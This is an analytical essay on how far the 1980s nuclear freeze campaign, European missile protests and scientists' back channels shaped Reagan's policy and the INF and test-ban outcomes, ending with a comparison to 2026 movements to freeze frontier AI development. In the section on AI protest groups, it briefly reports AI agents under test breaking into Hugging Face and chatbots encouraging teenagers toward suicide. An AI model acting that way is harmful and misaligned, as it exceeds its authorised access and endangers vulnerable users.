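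Reagan told Shultz that autumn that he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. This remark is harder to explain as part of the public relations effort. The idea horrified Shultz and other officials, so they had evidently not suggested it. Reagan seems to have believed both that the country needed a deterrent for now and that the two superpowers should eventually get rid of their nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that public pressure could make him consider acting on the second belief, but it does not show that the pressure gave him that belief.

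### The speech of January 1984

On 16 November 1983 Reagan told Shultz and McFarlane, by then national security adviser, to form a small secret group to review policy towards the Soviet Union. The group met three days later. The minutes, in the Reagan Library's *Saturday Group Notes*, are better evidence than memoirs because the members were not writing for the public.

Officials at the meeting gave several reasons for a new approach. Vice President George Bush said people were uneasy because they thought the two governments were not communicating. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, said the administration needed a credible negotiating position to keep the support of the public and the allies. McFarlane said three years of work had put the United States in a position of strength. Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department warned that Soviet leaders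 could be dangerous when in trouble, and he wanted to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Robert Gates of the CIA expected little progress before the election and suggested using the year to prepare for a second term. Neither the freeze campaign nor Able Archer appears in the minutes.

A policy paper handed out at the meeting explains some of the change in tone. It proposed basing policy on realism, strength and negotiation, and leaving three goals out of the explicit policy: challenging the legitimacy of the Soviet system, seeking military superiority and forcing the system to collapse. The paper called these goals "desirable" but warned that pursuing them openly would make other goals harder to reach. At least some officials therefore meant to soften their language without giving up these goals.

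Matlock drafted the speech. Reagan complained that an early version was pedestrian and contained nothing newsworthy. In a memo of 5 January, in the Reagan Library's *President Address*, Deaver and McFarlane agreed with him but advised against adding "startling new initiatives". They said the speech should correct an "unfounded fear" that his policies were making nuclear war more likely. The speech was aimed at American opinion makers, West European governments and publics, Soviet leaders and the Soviet people. They conceded that Reagan had "said all this before".

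This is direct evidence that public fear of nuclear war in America and Europe helped produce the speech. It is also evidence that the speech was not meant to change any negotiating position. According to the State Department, Reagan wrote in his diary that he and his staff had crafted it to answer Soviet propaganda that he was not sincere about peace, and to hold the door open to Moscow. Matlock later recalled that the West German foreign minister's aides said the minister had danced for joy as he read the text. The Soviet news agency dismissed the speech as the known American position, and Deaver and McFarlane had told Reagan nearly the same thing in private.

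### Other reasons for Reagan's turn

The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), puts much of the emphasis on the war scare of late 1983. The Arms Control Association likewise reports that some historians think Reagan was disturbed to learn that American nuclear exercises had led the Soviet Union to raise its alert level. The timing supports this explanation, since Reagan ordered the review within days of Able Archer. But the administration had begun talking to Moscow earlier. According to the Office of the Historian, Reagan signed a directive in January 1983 that set a four-part agenda for relations with the Soviet Union, including arms control. That spring Shultz began regular meetings with the Soviet ambassador, and Reagan joined one of them for two hours. Shultz told the secret group that the airliner attack had derailed plans for more. The January 1984 speech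 was therefore partly a return to an interrupted policy, and the scare may have made that return more urgent.

Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for decades, which explains the direction of his policy change better than its timing. This dislike also helps explain why he went further than his advisers wanted. Kieninger (2021), in *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft*, describes a nuclear-free world as a goal that Reagan and Gorbachev shared and Shultz worked to protect. Officials who wanted only to calm the public would have had no reason to want abolition, and most of Reagan's officials did not want it.

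The coming election gave Reagan another reason to sound conciliatory. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted his re-election plan, told Wittner that fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" and that Mondale seemed within striking distance for part of the summer. Mondale had been attacking Reagan for never having met a Soviet leader. In September 1984, days after a conciliatory speech at the United Nations, Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. Protest could still have mattered, since the freeze campaign had helped to make nuclear war an electoral issue. But the recession and Reagan's own early remarks about nuclear war had also hurt him, and Wirthlin's recollection does not separate their effects from the campaign's.

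The evidence that pressure from allies mattered is strongest for the talks on missiles in Europe. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US arms control agency, recalled that West European governments were "scared to death" of their publics. The Dutch government put off its decision on the missiles until 1985 because it doubted that parliament would agree. Deaver and McFarlane's memo shows that European opinion also mattered to the January speech. The freeze campaign may have encouraged the European movements, but they were already large before the campaign was, and they were protesting against missiles about to arrive in their own countries.

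### Congress and the MX missile

The strongest case that the freeze campaign influenced policy is that it did so through Congress, because the administration needed money for its weapons every year. In a radio address on 11 December 1982, Reagan told listeners that he could not restore the military balance or achieve arms reductions without their support and that of Congress, and asked them to back the MX missile (Reagan Library, 1982).

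Voters who feared nuclear war made their representatives want to be seen supporting arms control. Many of those representatives were also willing to fund the MX missile, but only if the administration was negotiating seriously. The administration therefore had to make its negotiating position look credible or risk losing the missile. McFarlane told Wittner in Boston Review that to get appropriations "you needed political support", which meant having "an arms control policy worthy of the name".

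The events of 1983 fit this account. After losing the MX votes of December 1982, Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to recommend what to do next. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission endorsed the MX but also backed a smaller missile that some Democrats in Congress wanted, and it urged a more flexible approach to START. Maar is right that the approval of MX money soon after the House freeze vote shows that many members supported the freeze only in words. But by trading their votes on the missile for a softer negotiating position, they may also have got more from Reagan than the resolution could.

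Shultz said at a conference in 1993 that the United States "basically" could not deploy land-based missiles, in which the Soviet Union had the advantage, and that this had always been a reason for "a hard push" on START. Frank Carlucci, a former defence secretary under Reagan, agreed that the trouble with the MX "tended to drive the arms control process". If they remembered correctly, opposition at home made a treaty more attractive by making it harder for the United States to compete in an unrestricted race in land-based missiles.

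The first step is the weak point, because there was a separate dispute over where to base the MX. The administration considered more than 30 ways to base it, and members of both parties had opposed an early plan to shuttle the missiles around the western states. By November 1982 the administration itself was asking for only 100 missiles, half the original number. Without the freeze campaign, Congress might well have cut the MX anyway, though it would have had less reason to demand progress in arms talks in return for its votes.

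The pressure also outlasted the campaign. After the 1984 election, Shultz warned Reagan that Congress would "not support key weapons systems without meaningful negotiations", and that allied support would be in doubt. By Wittner's account, Reagan then reined in the hardliners in his administration. This partly answers Peterson's objection that the campaign had faded too early to influence the later treaties, since members of Congress can keep the positions they took when a movement was strong even after it declines.

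### How far the influence went

The freeze campaign did little to change whether Americans supported a freeze. In June 1981, before most of the country had heard of the campaign, 72 per cent told Gallup that they would favour a US–Soviet agreement not to build any more nuclear weapons, according to Santese. Average support for a freeze in 1983 was also 72 per cent, although the pollsters asked different questions. The campaign drew attention to a view that most people already held and gave them a specific proposal to support.

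The freeze campaign clearly changed official language. Reagan's aides wrote down their reasons for his new way of talking about nuclear war, and conservatives complained about the change. The new language lasted. Reagan (1983), *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction*, broadcast on 16 July, opened with John F. Kennedy's 1963 speech on peace, from the summer of the test ban.

The campaign probably also affected the administration's approach to negotiations, first by bringing forward the START proposal and then, through Congress, by making it politically damaging to appear uninterested in an agreement. Without the campaign, Reagan would still have had allies to satisfy, an election to fight and his own wish to be rid of nuclear weapons, so he would probably have moved in the same direction, but later or less urgently. The documents do not support Wittner's stronger claim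 that pressure from the movement and public opinion made disarmament a top priority.

The campaign did not get a freeze. Over Reagan's two terms, the United States spent 39 per cent more, after inflation, on researching, developing, testing and producing nuclear weapons than in the previous eight years. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, Reagan refused because he wanted to keep testing for new weapons and for SDI.

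## What moved the Soviet Union and produced the arsenal cuts

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles planned for Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles, and Soviet leaders refused. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty on much the same terms. Protesters in Western Europe did much to prompt the offer. Moscow's eventual acceptance is harder to explain, because Gorbachev's strong convictions, the strained Soviet economy and his advisers' years of talks with American scientists could all have contributed.

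### Protest in Western Europe, 1981 and 1983

NATO planned to send the missiles to bases in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, starting in late 1983, which gave protesters a date and places to organise around. In October 1981 at least 250,000 people marched in Bonn, the West German capital, which had 285,000 residents, according to an eyewitness account in German History in Documents and Images' *Protest March in Bonn*. That autumn Time's *Mitterrand backs a strong military in tandem with U.S. policy* reported crowds of about 200,000 each in Brussels, London and Rome. Only 40,000 marched in Paris, but France was not due to receive any missiles.

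The protests peaked on 22 October 1983, weeks before the first missiles were due. West Germans formed a human chain 108 kilometres long from Stuttgart to a barracks in Neu-Ulm where they expected the first Pershing IIs. Crowd counts for that day vary widely. Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles*, published that month, gives much lower figures than *1 Million People Demonstrate against NATO’s Dual-Track Decision*, from German History in Documents and Images. Time's figure for London is also much lower than the organisers' claim, which Hudson (2023) repeats in *A remarkable triumph for popular protest*.

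| Place, 22 October 1983 | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany as a whole | 700,000 | More than 1 million |
| Bonn | 350,000 | 500,000 |
| London | 200,000 | 400,000 |

A week later about 500,000 people marched in The Hague, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Even by the lower estimates, these demonstrations were among the largest in post-war Europe.

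Deployment went ahead anyway. The West German parliament approved it with the votes of Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition, and within days the first missiles were in place at Mutlangen, near Stuttgart, and at Sigonella in Sicily. Kohl had won an election that March. A poll commissioned by Time found that most people in the countries due to receive the missiles supported NATO's policy of preparing to deploy them while offering to negotiate. As with the freeze in America, many voters who disliked the weapons had other priorities.

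The West German movement lost the vote it had organised for, and Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues conclude in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO’s Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* that it failed in its immediate aim. But it made the next weapon harder to introduce. They write that later in the decade Kohl's government thought it could not face another public debate, this time over modernising NATO's short-range missiles.

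### How a bargaining ploy became a treaty

Reagan's offer, known as the zero option, took its content from the protesters' slogans. Cortright writes in The Nation that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger later attributed the idea to antinuclear groups and European politicians. At a 1981 National Security Council meeting, Secretary of State Alexander Haig opposed the idea even if Moscow would agree to it. By Cortright's account, officials accepted it because it was popular and because they expected the Kremlin to refuse. The Kremlin did refuse, which helped NATO because its leaders could tell voters they had offered to do without the missiles.

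The United States had made the offer in public, so it was hard to withdraw. Haig disliked it, and Nixon and Kissinger later wrote that accepting it would undermine Western security and could break up NATO. But once Gorbachev accepted, an American president who backed out would have had to explain why he was rejecting his own proposal. The protesters therefore have a strong claim to have shaped the terms of the INF Treaty.

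The protesters have a weaker claim to have secured Soviet agreement. Soviet leaders refused the zero option while NATO had no such missiles in Europe and accepted it after NATO had deployed them. The Pershing IIs and cruise missiles were the first American-controlled missiles in Europe since the early 1960s that could reach the Soviet Union, so Moscow now had something to gain from a ban. If the protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, NATO would have had nothing to trade. Their failure to stop it may be part of the reason they got their treaty, much as the opponents of the Safeguard missile defence may have gained from losing narrowly in 1969. But Gorbachev might have given up the SS-20s without a trade, since he made several other concessions for nothing in return.

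### The test moratorium and the seismologists

Some of Gorbachev's advisers had been in contact with American scientists since before he took power. After Reagan announced SDI in 1983, the fusion physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Von Hippel (2013), who chaired the federation, recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that the committee reminded the Americans that their own physicists had persuaded Soviet colleagues in the 1960s that missile defences were futile, and asked whether they had changed their minds. The federation replied that it had not. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser.

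These contacts may have affected Soviet policy even before Gorbachev. In August 1983, under Yuri Andropov, the Soviet Union stopped testing anti-satellite weapons and proposed a treaty against them. Von Hippel wrote in Physics Today that talks between the Soviet and American academies of sciences helped to persuade the Soviet government to stop, and that its draft treaty owed a good deal to a model that Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried had written with the Union of Concerned Scientists. If so, the Union of Concerned Scientists had some influence on Soviet policy while it had little on the White House.

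Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join. Reagan's officials replied that the Soviet Union had stopped only after testing a new generation of warheads, and that nobody could verify a ban.

Velikhov set out to answer the second objection without waiting for the American government. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, he told von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group set up seismic stations to check that it was not testing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed stations around both countries' test sites. The NRDC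 signed an agreement with Velikhov within days. It quickly raised $1 million from American foundations, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), and its seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July.

The team chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than those normally used to study earthquakes, because a small explosion hidden by an earthquake at lower frequencies can be visible at higher ones. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) illustrates this with recordings from a Norwegian seismic array on 14 September 1979. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, a distant earthquake hid a half-kiloton explosion, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, the earthquake was much fainter and the explosion stood out clearly. Von Hippel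 showed Gorbachev this recording in July 1986.

The project's speed mattered. When Velikhov briefed the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, many members objected to letting in foreigners without an American concession in return. Gorbachev asked him whether the work should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he answered, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" The story is second-hand and makes both men look good, but the seismologists did arrive within two months of the agreement and were allowed to stay.

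Velikhov also used foreign attention to strengthen his case in Moscow. He organised an international scientists' conference there in July 1986, partly to show Soviet leaders that the world had noticed the moratorium. The participants urged Gorbachev to extend it beyond its August deadline, and he did, until February 1987. Gorbachev had begun the moratorium before the seismologists were involved, so they did not prompt that decision, but they probably made it easier for him to continue while the United States kept testing.

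The moratorium did not persuade Reagan, but it impressed Congress. Representative Markey, who had introduced the freeze resolution, showed the first recording from Kazakhstan to the House. In August 1986 the House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union reciprocated. Supporters needed another six years to win enough votes in the Senate, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

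### Reykjavik and the separation of missiles from SDI

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, each superpower would halve the nuclear weapons that could reach the other, and both would eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe. The National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents, records that the head of the American arms control agency called the plan "largely propaganda". But Reagan welcomed it, and Shultz told him that it would raise hopes for Reagan's own vision of a world without nuclear weapons.

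When the two leaders met at Reykjavik, Iceland, that October, they came close to agreeing on very deep cuts. But Gorbachev insisted on a package in which he would agree to cut long-range missiles and remove the missiles in Europe only if the United States confined SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement. He complained afterwards in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the package was aimed at "killing" SDI.

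Over the next four months Gorbachev gave up the package. Politburo notes in the National Security Archive show that by 30 October he had largely accepted Reagan's terms for further SDI research. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, told a conference in Moscow that SDI was "a Maginot Line in space", an expensive barrier that an enemy would go around. Von Hippel (2026) writes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that he and Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, had visited Sakharov the night before, and that Stone had predicted SDI would collapse of its own weight. The KGB recorded the conversation and had it translated for Gorbachev.

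Stone had been making a related argument in Moscow since April 1985. According to Evangelista, he told Soviet colleagues, who believed SDI made disarmament impossible, that cuts would in fact stop SDI, because Americans would see no need for a shield once missiles were being removed. Congress had already begun to limit the programme, so Soviet leaders had evidence that American critics could restrain it without a treaty.

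Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev made the decisive written case for separating the issues in a memorandum of 25 February 1987. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls it surprising that he argued mainly from domestic politics and did not appeal to Soviet security or to SDI. Gorbachev also considered world opinion. According to Politburo notes published by the Archive, he said that the step most likely to impress it would be to untie the package and agree to cut 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles. Within days of the memorandum, he announced that he would accept a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe.

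These documents only partly support the scientists' account. Velikhov and his colleague Roald Sagdeev had advised Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat a missile shield with cheap countermeasures, and dropping his demand would have been riskier without that advice. But Yakovlev's memorandum does not rely on the technical argument, and Gorbachev still worried that the Americans were playing for time to develop SDI. He probably made the concession for its political benefits, with the scientists' advice making it seem safe.

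Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Under it, the superpowers destroyed about 2,700 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet side made most of the late concessions, including agreeing to give up the newly deployed Oka missile, which Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* counts among the Soviet military's most advanced systems. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads, because American officials thought verifying this would be too intrusive.

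### Convictions, the economy and the American build-up

Gorbachev gave the movements some of the credit. In a May 1988 interview with the Washington Post, which Wittner quotes, he said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions and demands of scientists, doctors, ecologists and antiwar organisations. He had good reason to flatter Western sympathisers, but his actions were consistent with what he said. He often met leaders of these movements and let some of them into secret sites. Von Hippel adds that Gorbachev thought military-industrial complexes dominated nuclear policy in both countries and saw Western antinuclear movements as allies against them.

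Evangelista gives the most developed account of how outsiders could influence such a closed state. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he argues that a network of disarmament advocates had considerable success in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defence. Few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but a leader who accepted an idea could impose it on everyone else. After 1989 the system opened up and advocates could campaign more freely, but their ideas were harder to carry out because opponents could now resist them. This explains why a handful of physicists could have so much influence in Moscow, but it also means their success depended on a leader who wanted to listen.

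Comparing Gorbachev with his predecessors suggests that the leader mattered a great deal. Andropov and Chernenko faced much the same American pressure but offered far less. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing within five months of taking office and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons within a year. The change of leader explains this speed better than American pressure does, though the pressure could have taken time to work.

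Economic strain made arms restraint attractive to any Soviet leader, and Evangelista lists it among the main causes. He quotes Khrushchev's remark in 1960 that missiles "are not cucumbers", meaning that people cannot eat them. But the Soviet economy had been in relative decline since the 1970s, and Gorbachev's predecessors had lived with the strain before he took office in 1985. It therefore helps explain why he wanted cuts more than it explains their timing.

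The evidence is weaker for the claim that SDI forced the Soviet Union to spend so much that it had to give in. In 1984 Sagdeev and a colleague led a study that advised against copying SDI, and over the two years after September 1985 the Soviet government phased out most of its own comparable programmes. SDI also delayed the treaties. The talks on long-range weapons stalled after Reagan announced it, the Reykjavik summit failed because the two sides disagreed about it, and the INF Treaty became possible when Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on it. SDI's defenders can still argue that it gave Gorbachev a reason to negotiate in the first place.

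Without Western protest, Gorbachev would probably still have sought deep cuts. But he would have had no American offer ready to accept, and less reason to expect that his concessions would win him support in the West.

### Kazakhstan

Protest had a more direct effect inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet military had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests near Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, since 1949. On 12 and 17 February 1989, radioactive material leaked from underground tests there. Nine days after the second leak, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet parliament, interrupted a televised reading of his work to call for a protest. About 5,000 people came to the writers' union two days later and founded the Nevada–Semipalatinsk movement, named in solidarity with Americans protesting at the Nevada test site.

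The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing* recounts the campaign. More than a million people signed its petition within days. On 6 August about 50,000 gathered near the site and threw stones towards it, a Kazakh custom for driving off evil. By December the Soviet government had admitted that the movement had led it to cancel 11 of its 18 planned tests. It then offered to close the site by 1993 after 27 more tests, but the campaigners refused. Miners threatened to strike, and their chief demand was an end to the tests. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk had already taken place, on 19 October 1989 according to Vlast's *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (2025).

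The government's admission that it cancelled tests because of protest is stronger evidence than historians have for almost any effect of the American freeze campaign. But the movement also had unusual advantages: its demand was local, and Moscow could grant it without negotiating with anyone. Gorbachev's reforms had made protest safer, and Kazakh officials quietly supported the movement. Kassenova, a historian of Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament, notes that the republic's government closed the site on 29 August 1991, just after a failed coup had thrown Moscow into turmoil. The movement had stopped the tests while the Soviet state still functioned, but the collapse of central power made it possible to close the site.

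The military tried to move its testing to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. The Kazakh campaigners objected to passing the danger on to others and joined forces with activists there. The Soviet Union conducted only one more test, in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev declared another moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin continued in Russia. Von Hippel says that the US Congress ended American testing in 1992 in response. The Kazakh protests therefore probably contributed to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, though their effect depended on decisions by several other people.

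### Attempts to measure the effect of protest

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf used statistics and case studies to show that protest sometimes made American presidents more willing to seek arms talks with Moscow. This fits the events of 1981 and 1982, when Reagan opened talks earlier than his hardliners wanted. But Knopf had few presidents to compare, and opening talks does not guarantee a treaty.

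The sociologist Marco Giugni was more sceptical. In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004) he compared ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland, and tested whether policy changed after protest rose. He found that protest achieved little by itself and more when it also had public opinion and political allies on its side. Peace movements had the weakest results. His method is more systematic than a historian's judgement about one campaign, but he measured peace policy by defence spending, which a treaty that scraps one class of missile may hardly affect. His result therefore does not rule out that peace movements influenced the INF Treaty.

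*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a post written to find precedents for protests against AI, is the only one of the three to put probabilities on particular outcomes. Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze" by 20–40 percentage points, and the probability of the treaties that followed by 5–15 percentage points.

If protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's policy, the two ranges imply that this change raised the treaties' chances by about 25 percentage points at the low end (0.05 ÷ 0.20) and 38 at the high end (0.15 ÷ 0.40). Those increases are plausible for treaties that also needed Gorbachev. But the calculation leaves out protest's effects on European governments and perhaps on Gorbachev himself, which could also have influenced the treaties.

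The exact numbers deserve little weight. Harrison openly reports spending between two and five hours on each case and having taken part in AI protests, and gives no calculation behind the ranges. The first estimate also has a badly defined outcome, since Reagan changed his language and his approach to negotiations but never moved towards a freeze. Harrison's evidence for that change relies heavily on a single remark Reagan made to Shultz about abolishing nuclear weapons. The estimates are best read as an informed guess that protest mattered more to Reagan's policy than to the treaties, and the documents support that ordering.

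### How far the cuts went and how long they lasted

The combined American and Soviet stockpile peaked at about 60,000 warheads in 1986 and fell to about 8,000 by 2018. The INF Treaty accounts for little of this decline. START, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, down from about 12,000 American and 10,000 Soviet ones in 1985. Much of the rest followed from the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush began withdrawing thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty because he was worried about who would control the Soviet ones, and Gorbachev responded with withdrawals of his own. Protest and private diplomacy helped start the cuts, but they did not cause the Soviet collapse, which made the cuts much deeper.

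The treaties have lasted less well than the reductions.

| Treaty | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States withdrew in 2019, and Russia followed |
| START I, 1991 | Expired in 2009; its successor, New START, expired in February 2026 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Never entered into force |

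The United States left the INF Treaty after Russia tested a missile the treaty banned, though von Hippel says it also wanted to match China's medium-range missiles. No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. START and its successors covered only deployed warheads, and the United States kept others in reserve, so it could double its deployed force fairly quickly. The world total has probably risen by a few hundred in the past three years as China has expanded its arsenal. The informal halt to testing has held up better. Only North Korea has conducted a confirmed nuclear test since 1998, although American officials have accused Russia and China of small secret tests.

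One of the most lasting reductions began in October 1991, when the MIT physicist Thomas Neff proposed to a senior Soviet nuclear official that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. They were attending a workshop that von Hippel and colleagues had helped to organise. Washington and Moscow took up the idea, and between 1993 and 2013, 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads supplied roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. The reduction is lasting because uranium burned in a reactor cannot be recovered, whereas a government can leave a treaty or load stored warheads back onto its missiles.

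## The case for a mass movement to freeze AI, and the objections

In 2026 some campaigners against AI adopted the word "freeze", linking their cause to Randall Forsberg's nuclear freeze campaign. An AI freeze would stop the companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, from developing more capable ones, usually until the companies meet stated safety conditions. Many supporters fear that people could lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and that everyone might die as a result. Others want to protect jobs, children or the land where a company plans to build a data centre. Supporters disagree about whether to form a single movement, and some people who share their fears think any mass movement would do harm.

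### Lovely's argument

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued for a mass movement in *Freeze AI!*, a September 2026 article in The Nation adapted from his book *Obsolete*. He says that the nuclear freeze movement had a simple demand and a broad coalition, that it led to far more than it asked for, and that campaigners against AI can copy it.

Lovely agrees with Forsberg about what a movement should demand. Forsberg wrote that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because the arguments were technical, and Lovely thinks AI campaigners have repeated the mistake of relying on technical arguments. Randy Kehler said the freeze had broken the hold of a "nuclear priesthood", and Lovely sees a similar priesthood in AI, which prefers detailed proposals and private influence to mass politics. He writes that people don't need to understand linear algebra to object to what the AI companies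 are doing.

The record supports him on recruitment. But Forsberg's proposal was simple partly because it left hard questions open, and its opponents in the House filled the gaps with amendments. An AI freeze also leaves such questions open. Phil Aroneanu, founder of the campaign group Irreplaceable Education Fund, says a halt must define which work stops, how anyone would check, and what would happen to violators, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development*.

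The claim about the coalition holds up best. Lovely describes retired admirals working alongside Hollywood celebrities, and labour unions alongside people who wanted a balanced budget. He says less about how the organisers kept such people together, which they did largely by leaving other issues out of the campaign. They refused to add opposition to American military interventions, and in California Harold Willens cut a passage about social spending because polls suggested it would lose votes.

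Lovely's boldest claim is that Reagan's change of tone gave Gorbachev the political freedom at home to pursue agreements that began cuts of more than 80 per cent in both arsenals. At Reykjavik, the two leaders nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. Lovely concludes that an international treaty on AI is less fanciful than people say.

There is good evidence that the campaign worried the White House. Lovely quotes William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, who wrote that "the fact that the activists have our attention should be kept secret." The later steps in the argument are much weaker. Gorbachev made most of the late concessions himself, after the American campaign had faded, and the Soviet collapse accounts for much of the 80 per cent. Protest in Western Europe also did more than the freeze to shape the 1987 treaty. Large results did follow a modest demand, but they depended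 on a Soviet leader whom campaigners in 1982 could not have counted on.

*National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable's recruiting page for a protest in October 2026, gives a cruder version in which a million people filled Central Park, and Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink". Irreplaceable told supporters that "they walked out in 1982" and that it was now their turn. But the 1982 rally was on a Saturday, and the first treaty came five years later.

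### The groups and their size

PauseAI, founded in 2023 to call for a pause in frontier AI development, is now a confederation of groups in 17 countries. More people volunteer when there is bad news about AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that sign-ups reached 681 in the week in September when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone.

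Its London marches have grown as well. A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. In February 2026, a march that PauseAI organised with a new group, Pull the Plug, had about 300 people at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day (Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*). PauseAI's next big march, on 21 November, had roughly 1,000 people according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds".

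Pull the Plug has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Its founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Members interrupt industry dinners and conferences, and one speech from a chair at a London conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram. The group does not call itself anti-AI. Pull The Plug's *About Us* asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people advised by experts would make binding decisions about AI. Hundreds joined the group's march on 5 December, which Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

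Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, by a reporter who was there, calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Most people the reporter spoke to worried mainly that AI would take over the world, but several speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves.

Irreplaceable started in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that Irreplaceable held walkouts in about 50 cities and on college campuses on 20 October, but that only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* gives a slightly higher count.

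On 12 November Irreplaceable's education fund and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX in a California court, asking a judge to stop the five companies from developing and releasing new models. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and they rely heavily on what the companies' own executives have said about the danger. They write in the complaint that "no other industry" may treat unsafe products "as inevitable" (Common Dreams). An order from this court would bind the companies at once, unlike the nuclear freeze resolution, which had no legal force even as its supporters wrote it.

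On 30 November Semafor reported that an anti-AI group was launching another campaign. Rothman responded in National Review the next day, writing that the most uncompromising opponents of AI had chosen the nuclear freeze as their model.

### Measured against 1982

| Test | Nuclear freeze | AI campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | New York, June 1982: 750,000 to 1 million | London, November 2026: hundreds to about 1,000 |
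| Organisations | Hundreds of national bodies, including 25 national unions | 22 partners in Irreplaceable's walkout |
| Ballots | A freeze won in 9 of 10 states in 1982 | Limits on data centres won 40 of 41 votes in November 2026 |
| Opinion | 72 per cent for a freeze, on average, in 1983 | About 80 per cent for regulation even if it slows innovation |

The difference in turnout is enormous. If every walkout on 20 October had been the size of the one at OpenAI, the national total would have been about 1,200 people, though some were probably larger. But Americans were willing to protest that month. Three days earlier, the anti-Trump movement "No Kings" had held an estimated 3,000 events (The Straits Times' *Across the US, ‘No Kings’ events seek to boost early voting*).

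Irreplaceable was only about two months old, and two months after Forsberg published her Call, the freeze campaign had little more than a four-page paper and some signatures in Massachusetts. But PauseAI is three years old, and the freeze filled Central Park in just over two years. The national press also ignored the freeze for most of that time, whereas AI protests get coverage when a few dozen people attend. Lovely's partial explanation is that the nuclear danger was undeniable and peace groups were already organised. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, gave another reason, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

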